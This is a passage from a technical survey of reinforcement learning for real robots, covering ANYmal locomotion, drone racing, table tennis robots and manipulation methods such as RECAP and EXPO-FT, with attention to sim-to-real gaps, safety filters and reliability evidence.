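The first term trains the student to match its action $a_t$ to the teacher's action $\bar a_t$. The second trains it to reconstruct $\bar l_t$, the teacher's compressed summary of the hidden facts, from the student's history. This can work because the ground affects how the body moves. For example, a foot on ice slides further than would be expected from its joint torques.

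During this stage, the student controlled the walking, and the teacher supplied the correct action for every state the student reached. Training only on the teacher's own walks would have given the student no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

A longer history helped most where contact was awkward. With two seconds of history instead of 0.02 seconds, the policy climbed higher steps and drifted 35.5 per cent less under a steady sideways force. It also developed a reflex that nobody had programmed, lifting a front foot much higher on the next swing after that foot caught on the edge of a step.

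### ANYmal outside the simulator

The 2019 tests by Hwangbo and colleagues took place on flat ground. Given a series of random speed commands, the learned policy missed the target speed by an average of 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best earlier controller, and used less power. The getting-up policy worked from all nine starting positions, including one almost upside down, but only after the team relaxed the limits on joint speed. The policies kept working for more than three months while other people used the robot, added weight and replaced a motor unit with one whose spring was three times as stiff.

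Lee and colleagues trained their policy in a simulator that contained only rigid ground, yet the same policy walked through mud, snow, moss, running water and thick vegetation. It averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud, while the earlier hand-designed controller averaged 0.20 on both. These averages overstate the older controller's performance because they exclude the times it fell and an operator had to set it upright. The learned policy also carried a ten-kilogram load, more than a fifth of the robot's weight, over steps up to 13.4 centimetres high, although training had never included a load.

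At the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots search underground spaces and nobody may touch them, the policy controlled two ANYmal robots during four one-hour missions without failing. This was an achievement for 2020, but the sample is small. If the missions amounted to four hours of walking, a policy that fails once every 80 minutes on average would still complete them without a failure about one time in twenty.

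ANYmal's terrain-aware policies use a height map built from laser scans, and Rudin and colleagues found that errors in this map made the real robot less robust than its simulated copies. The problem occurred mainly at high speed, so they limited the real robot's commanded speed to 0.6 metres per second. In simulation, robots trained with the same method had climbed 20-centimetre steps at 0.75 metres per second with nearly 100 per cent success.

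Miki and colleagues trained the policy itself to handle unreliable terrain maps. According to *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022), a report on three walking systems, their network learns how much to rely on the terrain data, so it can fall back on blind walking when the data are poor. On the Etzel, a Swiss mountain, the robot climbed 120 metres over wet rock, roots and slopes of up to 38 per cent. It reached the top in 31 minutes, four minutes faster than the signposted time for hikers. The whole hike took 78 minutes, and the robot stopped only to have a detached shoe refitted and its batteries swapped.

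The method also works on other robots. Rudin and colleagues trained the smaller Unitree A1 and the two-legged Cassie in simulation, and Cassie needed only one extra reward, for standing on a single foot. Newer papers still cite their set-up, such as *FastTD3* (2025), on humanoid control, and *SOMA* (2026), on a four-legged robot that handles stacks of objects. Progress on harder skills has been slower. In 2024, Tang and colleagues found that researchers had validated learned jumping and fall recovery only on flat surfaces, and that policies trained end to end typically struggled on terrain with only a few scattered footholds.

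### Where the simulator is wrong

Training robot hands in simulation has taken more computation than training legs. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube. Rudin and colleagues report that this training took several months, and that training the hand for an earlier task, turning a block, took up to 14 days. Like other systems of its generation, the cube project spread the simulation over thousands of processors.

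In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) count OpenAI's hand among the notable successes of simulated training, along with DeXtreme, a more recent project that moved in-hand manipulation from simulation to a real hand. They argue that the approach scales badly to general household work because someone has to model each object and build each scene, and because the look of real surfaces and the behaviour of things that bend are hard to simulate realistically.

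ANYmal had little trouble on soft ground, which is a little surprising because, as Lee and colleagues say, simulators could not represent mud, snow or crumbling soil. They conclude that simulating such variety may not be necessary, since training with slips and trapped feet on rigid ground prepared the robot well enough. This may not apply to robot hands, because a robot folding a shirt has to control how the cloth deforms, whereas a walking robot only has to stay upright in the mud.

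Researchers also simplify contact to make simulation faster. Rudin and colleagues kept collision shapes only for the feet, shanks, knees and body, and their simulator ignored contact between robots, so the simulated robots could walk through one another. Hwangbo and colleagues needed 41 collision shapes to simulate a robot getting up off the floor, where it may lie on its own legs.

Random noise doesn't reproduce some sensor failures. Rudin and colleagues varied each simulated ground-height reading independently by up to ten centimetres, but snow, water and dense bushes cause more systematic errors in laser scanners and cameras. For example, a whole thicket can look like solid ground.

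None of the five kinds of terrain in that work includes people or anything else that moves. A child standing in front of the robot would at best appear in the network's input as raised ground. Simulating people well enough to train around them is much harder than simulating stairs, because people react to the robot and behave in far more varied ways. Tang and colleagues add that safety requirements are strictest for robots that work around people.

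### Training inside a learned video model

The simulator can also be learned instead of built by hand. A *world model*, in this sense, is a network that takes a camera image and a robot action and generates the next image. After training on recordings of real robots, it can produce a video of what would probably happen if the robot took certain actions, without anyone having to model the objects or measure their friction.

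*World-Gymnast* uses such a model to improve a vision-language-action model already trained on demonstrations. Training starts from a single picture and an instruction. The policy proposes actions and the world model generates the resulting frames, for up to 40 steps. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, then scores the video 1 if the task looks complete and 0 if not.

The policy makes eight attempts from each starting picture. The advantage of attempt $k$ is its reward compared with the group:

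$$\hat A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward of the eight attempts and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. A clipped objective like PPO's then uses these advantages to update the policy. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, their rewards are the same, so training skips the group.

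Sharma and colleagues then ran the policies on real WidowX arms, with 50 attempts per task. They compared the starting policy with two versions of it, one trained further in SIMPLER (a conventional simulator built to resemble this robot's set-up) and one trained further in the world model.

| Task | Demonstrations only (%) | Plus SIMPLER (%) | Plus world model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 34 | 58 |
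| Close the drawer | 62 | 74 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8 | 40 | 78 |

The standard errors range from 2 to 10 percentage points, so the eggplant results are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the claimed 18-fold improvement is measured from a starting success rate of 4 per cent, or about two successes in 50.

The table's comparison with SIMPLER does not isolate the effect of the simulator. The starting policy so rarely finished a task in SIMPLER that Sharma and colleagues had to reward partial progress there, so the two versions differ in both reward and simulator. The SIMPLER version also had the advantage of training on digital copies of the test scenes, while the world-model version was not trained on those tasks.

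In a second comparison, Sharma and colleagues separated the effect of the world model from that of the learning method by using the same model to generate successful videos and training the policy to imitate them. This policy reached only 10 and 17 per cent on the eggplant tasks, so most of the gain there seems to come from learning by trial and error, including from failed attempts.

The method can also prepare a robot for a particular scene. Further training in the world model, starting from a photograph of the test drawer, raised the success rate for closing that drawer from 62 to 100 per cent but generally worsened performance on the other tasks.

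A conventional simulator follows physical rules that people wrote, even if those rules are crude, whereas a video model has only learned which events tend to follow others. It may show a gripper lifting an object that the gripper never properly held, and a policy can learn to rely on such mistakes. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this danger and add that GPT-4o's errors in judging success can also mislead training. They recommend rigorous safety verification before anyone uses these policies where safety matters.

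### Crashes that hurt nobody

Simulation makes training much safer. Hwangbo and colleagues point out that a policy can behave suddenly and chaotically during training. Their getting-up policy needed 79 days of simulated experience, and they created its starting poses by dropping the virtual robot from one metre in random orientations. Doing this repeatedly with the real 32-kilogram robot could damage it and injure people nearby.

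Simulation also lets a policy practice situations that a careful engineer would never allow on hardware, because simulated falls and shoves do no damage and designers can include as many as they like. A robot trained only under close protection would probably cope worse with its first real stumble. On this view, the complaint by Kahn and colleagues that researchers ignored safety during training is largely irrelevant to walking robots, because training them can no longer injure anyone.

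Training in simulation avoids the harm a robot could do while learning, but it gives no assurance about how the policy will behave in states the simulator never produced. The ANYmal papers contain good evidence for this. Hwangbo and colleagues found that two policies could perform equally well in simulation but very differently on the robot because of the activation function, which is applied inside each layer of the network. They explain that some activation functions have no upper limit, so the network can command extreme movements in states it never visited in training. They chose a bounded function, which limits how extreme the commands can be but does not ensure that they are sensible in those states.

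The first run on hardware is itself a hazard. The policies trained with the wrong motor models did no harm in simulation, but they made the real robot's legs thrash about. The high-speed policy used the full 40 newton-metres of torque that the motors could deliver. Rudin and colleagues sent their network's outputs to the motors without further filtering or constraint checks. Their reward penalised knocking the knees or shanks against something, but the penalty for each contact was only a thousandth of what the robot could earn in the same step by matching its commanded speed.

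Lee and colleagues' robot walked through snow and mud, which the simulator never produced, so a policy can handle some conditions missing from its training. But they learned this only by trying it, and could not have known from the training which unfamiliar surfaces were safe. They also say plainly that the robot, which cannot see, will walk off a cliff if someone orders it to.

The student policy's internal signals contained some of the information the robot would need to be more careful. After training the policy, Lee and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the height of the ground around each foot from those signals, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The uncertainty rose when a foot hit an unexpected step and stayed high in natural terrain. The team used these estimates only to study the policy, so high uncertainty did not make the robot slow down or stop.

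## Robots trained to play physical games against people

Drone racing and table tennis let researchers compare robots with skilled people. Researchers usually compare a walking robot with an older controller, because there are no human competitions in tasks such as crossing wet moss. Race times and match scores leave little doubt about how a robot performs against the best players, who have practised for years. The rules also fix the positions of the gates and the dimensions of the table, so engineers can model almost everything except the opponent.

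These games are still physically demanding. Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues (2026) report in *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* that a ball in high-level play can exceed 20 metres per second, often with less than half a second between shots. Failure means losing a point or a race, much as in the Atari games, but it can also break a drone.

### Swift against three champions

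In first-person-view drone racing, pilots steer small quadcopters through a series of gates while wearing headsets that show video from the drones' cameras. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three champions over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and Swift used only its onboard sensors and computer.

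Swift's software estimates the drone's position from camera images and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. This estimate drifts in fast flight. To correct the drift, a neural network finds the gates' corners in each image, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, compares them with a map of the track.

The policy is a separate network with two layers of 128 units. It receives 31 numbers, which describe the drone's estimated motion, the corners of the next gate and the previous action. It outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates, the same commands that a human pilot gives, and an ordinary flight controller turns them into motor commands. Kaufmann and colleagues trained it with PPO on 100 simulated drones, which took 50 minutes. The reward was

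$$r_t = \lambda_1\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + r_t^{\text{view}} + r_t^{\text{smooth}} - 5\,[\text{crash}]$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the next gate and $\lambda_1$ is a weight. The progress terms add up to the distance covered, so a faster drone earns more in an episode of fixed length. The view term rewards pointing the camera at the next gate, which makes the position estimate more accurate, and another term favours smooth commands. A crash costs five points and ends the episode.

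Kaufmann and colleagues measured the simulator's errors instead of randomising the drone's physics. They flew an early policy around the real track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. The errors in Swift's own position estimates were partly random, so they fitted a Gaussian process, which gives a range of plausible errors instead of a single value. The errors in simulated acceleration were mostly repeatable, so they predicted each one from the five most similar recorded moments. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy further.

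In a simulated test with realistic errors, Swift's corrected policy completed the track, but neither a policy trained with domain randomisation nor a conventional planner could finish a single lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours Swift, because only Swift had the flight data. When they gave the other methods the same model of the position errors, these got further round the track, but only Swift completed it reliably.

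The champions had a week to practise on the course. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second faster than the best human time.

Swift lost 10 of its 25 races. It lost four because it collided with the opponent's drone and four because it collided with a gate. In the other two it was slower than its opponent.

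Swift's policy received no information about the other drone, so it could not avoid that drone or adjust its risk to the state of the race. Human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead. If, for example, flying at full speed carries a 20 per cent chance of crashing and a slower path only 5 per cent, the slower path is clearly better once the opponent has crashed. Swift would still fly at full speed because training had rewarded speed in every situation.

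The pilots flew remotely, so nobody had to stand among the drones during a race. The hardware had less protection, because the crash penalty applied only in training and Swift had no separate component to block a dangerous command during a race. The Kalman filter estimated the uncertainty of each position measurement, partly by recalculating it with 20 slightly altered sets of gate corners. But the policy received only the filter's best estimate, so it could not slow down when that estimate was poor. Swift could also fail if the lighting differed from what its vision system had seen in training, and it had not been trained to recover after a crash, whereas human pilots can often carry on.

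### The 2025 race in Abu Dhabi

A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed some of Swift's advantages. The organisers chose the track, supplied drones with a single forward-facing camera, and banned motion capture. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which was built at Delft University of Technology and reached about 100 kilometres per hour. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team's system, which reached 43.2 kilometres per hour in the main time trial and still took podium places in several events.

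MonoRace's control network has three layers of 64 units and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second, without the intermediate flight controller that Swift uses. The Delft team relied on domain randomisation, varying most physical properties of the simulated drone by 40 per cent or more for most of its networks. MonoRace won a real race using this method, which had failed in Kaufmann and colleagues' simulated test, although MonoRace also had a different drone model and wider sensor safeguards.

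MonoRace also won a knockout tournament against three world-champion pilots, but its three heats are weak evidence of relative speed because the organisers recorded no time for the human pilot in any of them, and none for the drone in the final. Comparing times from different heats gives better evidence. The drone finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while two of its opponents took between 19.71 and 24.07 seconds in the heats they completed.

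Bahnam and colleagues trained several networks and named each after its best time in seconds. M23, the most reliable, completed 88.4 per cent of 43 flights, and most of its failures came from development or hardware problems. M17, which won the time trial, completed 5 of 7. With so few flights, its true success rate could be from about 29 to 96 per cent. The team raced its fastest networks against the human pilots, which is reasonable when a crash loses only one heat.

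The crash penalty was the same for all these networks. For M23, the team instead capped the rewarded speed at 10 metres per second. M17's cap of 99 was effectively no limit. The team also penalised abrupt motor commands in some networks after an early policy overheated the motors by switching them between minimum and maximum.

The simulator predicted lap times well but not crashes. All the networks completed about 90 per cent of simulated runs, because the simulator did not properly represent errors in the camera-based position estimate. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, said in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that training used a physics simulator without simulated vision, because a separate system gave the control network the drone's estimated position and motion.

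M17's two crashes both began when hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, and its false readings corrupted the position estimate. The team changed the software to compare each reading with the acceleration expected from a model of the drone. When the two differed too much, the software used the model's value instead and raised the filter's uncertainty, so that the filter relied more on the camera. M17 completed all three flights made with this correction, but three flights are too few to establish that the problem was fixed.

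The filter also rejected camera measurements that were implausible given its current uncertainty. This helped the drone complete the track with half its images corrupted by electrical interference. As in Swift, however, the filter did not pass its uncertainty to the control network, which Bahnam and colleagues say "expects perfect state estimation". The network therefore could not make the drone fly more cautiously when the estimate became doubtful.

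### Table tennis from amateur to professional level

Google DeepMind's robot was the first learned system to reach amateur level in competitive table tennis. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes an industrial arm mounted on two rails and trained in separate skills, such as forehand and backhand shots. A higher-level controller chose a skill for each incoming ball, using records of how well each skill had performed, and adjusted its choices during a match.

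The table tennis robot won 13 of 29 matches against people it had not played before. It beat every beginner, won 55 per cent of its matches against intermediate players and lost to all the advanced ones. The matches used modified rules, and the robot did not serve. Stronger players found that it struggled with underspin and with low balls, partly because it had to keep its paddle clear of the table to avoid damage. The robot used records of its past performance to help choose between skills, but it could not tell from these averages when a ball was unlike any in its training.

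Sony AI's robot, Ace, plays under competition rules with almost no changes. Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, with an average error of three millimetres. Three more cameras follow the ball through moving mirrors and measure its spin from the logo printed on it.

A policy chooses the next movement of Ace's eight joints every 32 milliseconds. Dürr and colleagues trained it in simulation, one shot at a time, with soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that also rewards varied actions. The reward depended on whether the robot missed the ball, hit it without returning it or returned it successfully, with further terms for placement or spin. It did not include winning points, because that would have required a realistic simulation of how human opponents respond.

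Ace has a *safety filter*, a component outside the policy that changes or blocks dangerous actions. It works in four steps:

1. The policy proposes where each joint should be, and how fast it should be moving, 32 milliseconds later. A mapping keeps these targets within the robot's physical limits.
2. One program plans a smooth movement to that point, and another plans how the arm could then come to rest.
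3. The robot checks whether the movement and the stop that follows it would hit the table or the robot itself.
4. If both are clear, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise it carries out the stopping movement from the previous round, which has already passed the check.

The robot never starts a new movement without a checked way to stop, whatever the policy proposes. But this guarantee covers only the table and the robot, and it depends on the robot following its planned path accurately.

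As further protection, the players wore goggles and were told to stay on their side of the table. A light curtain would trigger an emergency stop if they crossed to the robot's side. Nobody triggered it during the matches, so they did not test whether the robot would stop in time.

Ace also estimates the uncertainty of its spin measurements, which rises when the logo is out of sight. It starts with a fast estimate of the spin and switches to a slower, more accurate estimate once the slower one is certain enough. The policy receives the recent positions and spins with their times, but not the uncertainties.

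In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players, each with more than ten years of intensive training. It lost both matches against professionals, winning one of the seven games. Its strength was consistency, as it returned more than 75 per cent of shots at spins up to 450 radians per second (about 72 turns a second). Its winning shots were no faster than its other returns.

The results improved within a year. According to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*, Ace won one of two matches against professionals in December 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives its results against eight more from February to April 2026:

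| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace (%) | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100 | No |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75, then 100 | No |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0 | No |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100 | No |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100 | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33 | Yes |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50 | Yes |
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100 | Yes |

Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. She expected men with stronger serves or more power to break through its defence. Her estimate for the men's ranking looks generous, since Ace lost matches to three men whose best rankings were 99th, 211th and 296th.

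Sony AI retrained Ace on shots recorded in earlier matches, replaced its set of policies with one larger network and added a reward for moving early to where the ball would arrive. It also fitted more powerful motors to two joints. Ace still could not match the heaviest spin of its professional opponents.

### Humanoid robots and soccer

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained humanoid robots about half a metre tall to play one-on-one soccer with each other rather than with people. In simulation, the researchers first trained separate policies for getting up and for scoring. They then combined these skills in one policy, which improved through *self-play*, meaning that it trained against earlier copies of itself. Self-play provides steadily stronger opponents without a model of human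 behaviour, but the policy learns only about opponents that play as it does.

On the real robots, the policy took 63 per cent less time to get up than a scripted controller. The reward was mainly for playing well, but it also penalised knee torque because hard movements could damage the joints. The robots' small size limited the harm from falls, but the policy did not estimate its own uncertainty. A later version replaced the external motion-capture system with the robot's own camera.

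Humanoids have since played table tennis against people. HITTER, a 2025 system that combines a planner with a learned controller, can sustain long rallies with a person, but Dürr and colleagues list it among systems that ignore spin and do not serve. *From Hitter to Player* (2026) moves this work towards competitive play by separating body control from the choice of strategy.

### What a competitive win is evidence for

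A win against a champion is good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can control real hardware near its physical limits. It can also show some ability to cope with surprises. Net contacts are rare and hard to simulate, but when a ball clipped the net in one of Ace's matches, the robot began to change its movement 49 milliseconds later and returned the shot.

Winning is weak evidence of reliability, because a crash counts only as one lost race. Swift won 60 per cent of its races but lost 32 per cent through collisions, a rate no delivery company could accept. The trials are also far too few to establish reliability. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone crashes less than once in 1,000 flights, a team would need about 3,000 consecutive flights without a crash, in conditions like those in which the drone will be used.

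Conditions also vary far more outside the arena. Swift and MonoRace both relied on maps of gates with a known shape, and Ace played under controlled lighting with approved balls. A small change in conditions can cause a failure. At the same Abu Dhabi event, MonoRace raced against three other autonomous drones. It could not detect them, and it flew into one while trying to lap it.

Dürr and colleagues suggest that Ace's methods could apply to manufacturing and service robots. The control methods may well transfer, but the safety system would need a different design. Ace's collision check does not include the player, because the player is supposed to stay on the other side of the table. A robot that hands tools to a worker has to let the worker reach into its workspace, and a light curtain like Ace's would stop the robot each time the worker did so.

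## Training manipulation on the real robot

Ace and Swift could train in simulation because engineers can model a ball, a table or a gate accurately. Handling everyday objects is harder to model. When a robot pushes a network cable into a socket, whether it goes in depends on how the plastic catches and flexes over the last millimetre. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, trained a robot to drive a small screw with an electric screwdriver, which requires sub-millimetre accuracy. The screw does not always stand upright, and the screwdriver's tip is ten centimetres from where the gripper holds it, so an error of one degree at the hand moves the tip by 1.7 millimetres.

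Objects also vary too much to list. In $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold 11 types of laundry, from socks to button-up shirts, and to assemble boxes from flat cardboard sheets that bend and stick together. A learned world model avoids the modelling work but makes its own errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that such models cannot replace measurements on the physical robot.

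Training on hardware avoids these errors but gives up the simulator's speed. A single arm that needs 20 seconds for an attempt and 10 seconds to reset the scene makes 120 attempts an hour. PPO needs fresh data, which hardly mattered in simulation but is a serious problem at this rate. Researchers who train on real arms therefore mostly use methods that can learn from the same attempt many times.

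### Learning from old attempts

An off-policy method stores each step as four items: the state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Training draws random steps from this store and adjusts a value network $Q_\phi$, often called the critic, by the rule

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a'), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi\left(Q_\phi(s,a) - y\right)^2$$

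The target $y$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Each update moves the critic's estimate towards the target by a small step of size $\eta$. The target uses $\bar\phi$, a slowly changing copy of the network's weights, because otherwise each update would also shift the target. The rule works regardless of how the action $a$ was chosen, so the stored steps can come from an earlier policy or from a person using a joystick.

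A stored step can also become more informative over time. Suppose the arm tilted a plug slightly and received no reward, and the critic valued the resulting position at 0.5. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the target for tilting is 0.495. An hour later, the robot has learned to finish the insertion from that position, and the critic values it at 0.9. The same stored step then has a target of 0.891, so the critic learns that tilting was a good move without the robot repeating it.

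Taking the maximum in the rule tends to overestimate values. If two actions are each worth 0.5 but the critic estimates them at 0.4 and 0.6, the maximum is 0.6, and the error spreads to the values of earlier steps. The problem is worst for actions the robot has never tried, because the store holds no data to correct their estimates. To counter this, Xu and colleagues train two critics and use the lower estimate. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) trains ten critics, picks two at random for each target and uses the lower of their estimates.

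Long tasks with a reward only at the end are also difficult. The hardest part of the tasks in Xu and colleagues' work lasts 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 steps at 50 steps a second, and information about success has to pass back through all of them. They therefore let the policy choose ten actions at a time, called an action chunk, and valued the whole chunk:

$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^{i}\,r_{t+i} + \gamma^{10}\,Q_{\bar\phi}(s_{t+10},\,a'_{t+10:t+19})$$

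Choosing actions in groups of ten reduces 1,000 decisions to 100. When the policy instead chose one action at a time on a cable-insertion task, it could not reliably perform as well as the policy it had started from.

### From fleets of robots to one robot and an operator

Google's QT-Opt (2018), by Kalashnikov and colleagues, applied off-policy learning to grasping on seven robot arms. It learned from over 580,000 real grasps, as *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports, and succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts on objects it had not seen in training. Grasping from a bin suits this approach because the robot can check for itself whether it is holding something, and it resets the scene by dropping the object back in.

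Herzog and colleagues (2023) at Google then took the method out of the laboratory and had 23 mobile robots sort rubbish at waste stations in three office buildings. Over two years they collected 9,527 hours of robot experience, a scale few other organisations could match. They also used simulation to give the policy a start. The robots sorted with about 84 per cent accuracy in controlled tests and reduced contamination in the office bins by 40 to 50 per cent by weight.

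HIL-SERL, a system Berkeley researchers released in 2024 and later published in *Science Robotics*, needed only one robot and 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task. The tasks included assembling parts of a computer motherboard and of IKEA furniture, and success rates were close to perfect. The system trains a small network from scratch, beginning with a few demonstrations, while a person watches. When the robot gets stuck, the person takes over, moves the arm to a better position or completes the task, then returns control.

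Human intervention helps most when the reward is sparse, because random movements might take days to earn the first reward. A correction gives the critic an example of success that begins where the policy was failing. An older method, HG-DAgger, also collects corrections but only trains the policy to imitate them, so the policy can't be faster than the operator and learns nothing from its own unaided attempts. HIL-SERL stores the corrections with its other training data, so the policy can improve on a clumsy correction if it finds a movement that earns the reward sooner.

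HIL-SERL did much worse in later comparisons. Dong and colleagues tested it on four tasks with widely varying starting positions, and it succeeded in an average of only 5.5 of 30 attempts. With additional training it reached 27 of 30 at picking up a cube but only 13 at a pool shot. It also failed at Xu and colleagues' cable task. Xu had helped to develop HIL-SERL, so careless reimplementation by a rival probably doesn't explain that failure. But the set-up differed from the original in important ways. The robot ran at 50 steps a second instead of 10, and it lacked the *bounding box* that had limited the original's range of actions. The box protected the equipment and made learning easier, because the robot had fewer useless movements to try.

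RL-100 (2025), by Lei and colleagues, starts from a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations. It first improves this policy using recorded data, accepting an update only if a separate estimate predicts that the new policy will do better. The policy then trains on the real robot to remove the remaining failures. The first version of the paper reported success in all 900 evaluation trials across seven tasks, including folding cloth and pouring. One task had 250 successes in a row, which makes a failure rate above about 1.2 per cent unlikely under the same conditions.

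### Practice for a pretrained model

Vision-language-action models encode far more knowledge about objects than a small network trained on one task, but they learn mainly by imitating people, so they reproduce the speed and mistakes of the demonstrations. Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to improve them on real robots. PPO suits this poorly, partly because of the data it uses and partly because it needs the probability of each action. Like diffusion policies, many of these models have no simple formula for that probability.

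Amin and colleagues work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and their method is called RECAP. The company's announcement, Physical Intelligence's $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025), compares it to the way a person learns to assemble boxes, first from instruction, then from coaching and finally from practice. The model had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. For each new task, RECAP has five steps:

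1. People operate the robot remotely to demonstrate the task, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model attempts the task on its own, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
3. A second network, the value function, learns from all these recordings to predict how far the robot is from finishing.
4. A program uses the value function to label every recorded action as positive or negative, depending on how much progress followed it.
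5. The model trains again on all the recordings, with these labels as an extra text input. When the robot later performs the task, its input always includes the words "Advantage: positive".

The team can then repeat steps 2 to 5 with the improved model.

The reward is −1 for each step, 0 for a successful finish and a large negative number for a failure. For an attempt that will succeed, the value function therefore predicts the number of steps remaining, with a minus sign. (In practice, Amin and colleagues rescale the values to lie between −1 and 0.) The advantage compares the prediction at one moment with the prediction 50 steps, or one second, later:

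$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+49} r_i + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. Suppose the value function predicts that 1,000 steps remain. If it predicts 900 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot did in 50 steps what normally takes 100. If the robot instead drops the cardboard during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −50 − 1,200 + 1,000 = −250.

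An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, which the team usually sets so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own recorded actions qualify. The model then minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell) \;-\; \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t, \ell), \qquad I_t = \begin{cases}\text{positive} & A_t > \epsilon \\ \text{negative} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

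where $\ell$ is the written instruction and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Both terms are ordinary imitation, the first without the label and the second with it. Failed attempts stay in the training data, where they teach the model what a negative action looks like. The value function is simpler than the critics described above, since it averages over the people and earlier policies that produced the recordings and does not estimate what the best next action would achieve. Amin and colleagues accept this because they found it highly reliable.

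Every human correction counts as positive, on the assumption that experts always correct well. The value function may also rate the position just before a person stepped in too highly, since the attempt counts as a success even if it would have failed without help.

### What practice achieved

Amin and colleagues tested the method on a fixed pair of six-jointed arms. Practice more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. Success exceeded 90 per cent on all the tasks except varied laundry, which they measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

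The amount of practice was modest. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without corrections, and successes per hour rose by 50 per cent. Box assembly took 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Its successes per hour fell after the first round but reached twice the original rate after the second. In another test, the team used two rounds of 600 attempts to stop the robot folding a shirt with the collar facing down. The robot then folded it correctly 97 per cent of the time.

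To compare learning methods, the team trained policies on the same recordings using a version of PPO and a form of weighted imitation. Both policies folded laundry far more slowly than the one trained with the labelling method. This is good evidence that the labelling method helped, beyond the effect of having more data.

The company also ran the robot for 13 hours making espresso and for more than two hours folding laundry in an unfamiliar home, and had it assemble boxes for use in a factory. These runs show endurance but not how often the robot fails. With a success rate just above 90 per cent, a robot still fails in almost one attempt in ten, and the consequences vary. Most failures at box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time, whereas a failed espresso could mean spilled coffee.

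### Small networks that correct a large one

Retraining the whole model after every few hundred attempts is slow. Dong and colleagues, at Stanford University, instead add a small network that learns during the session to adjust the large model's actions. At each decision, the large model proposes eight short action chunks $a_1,\dots,a_8$. The small network adds a correction $\hat a_i$ to each, limited to a range $[-\beta,\beta]$, and the robot performs whichever of the 16 candidates the critic rates highest:

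$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, \{a_i,\; a_i + \hat a_i\}} Q_\phi(s,a)$$

The large model keeps training by imitation during the session. When the researchers froze it, the robot did not reach full success with the same amount of practice.

The EXPO-FT system starts from 10 to 40 demonstrations per task. After practice, it succeeded in all 30 attempts at each of eight tasks. The table shows how much practice each task took and how well two forms of imitation did.

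| Task | Practice (minutes) | Demonstrations only (of 30) | Imitating corrections (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a toy egg | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Hang the first light bulb | 18 | 23 | 18 |
| Hang the second light bulb | 35 | 21 | 25 |
| Plug in the lights | 16 | 23 | 24 |
| Scoop sweets | 20 | 22 | 28 |
| Pick up a cube | 14 | 22 | 26 |
| Put a flower in a bottle | 14 | 14 | 24 |
| Pocket a pool ball | 18 | 23 | 14 |

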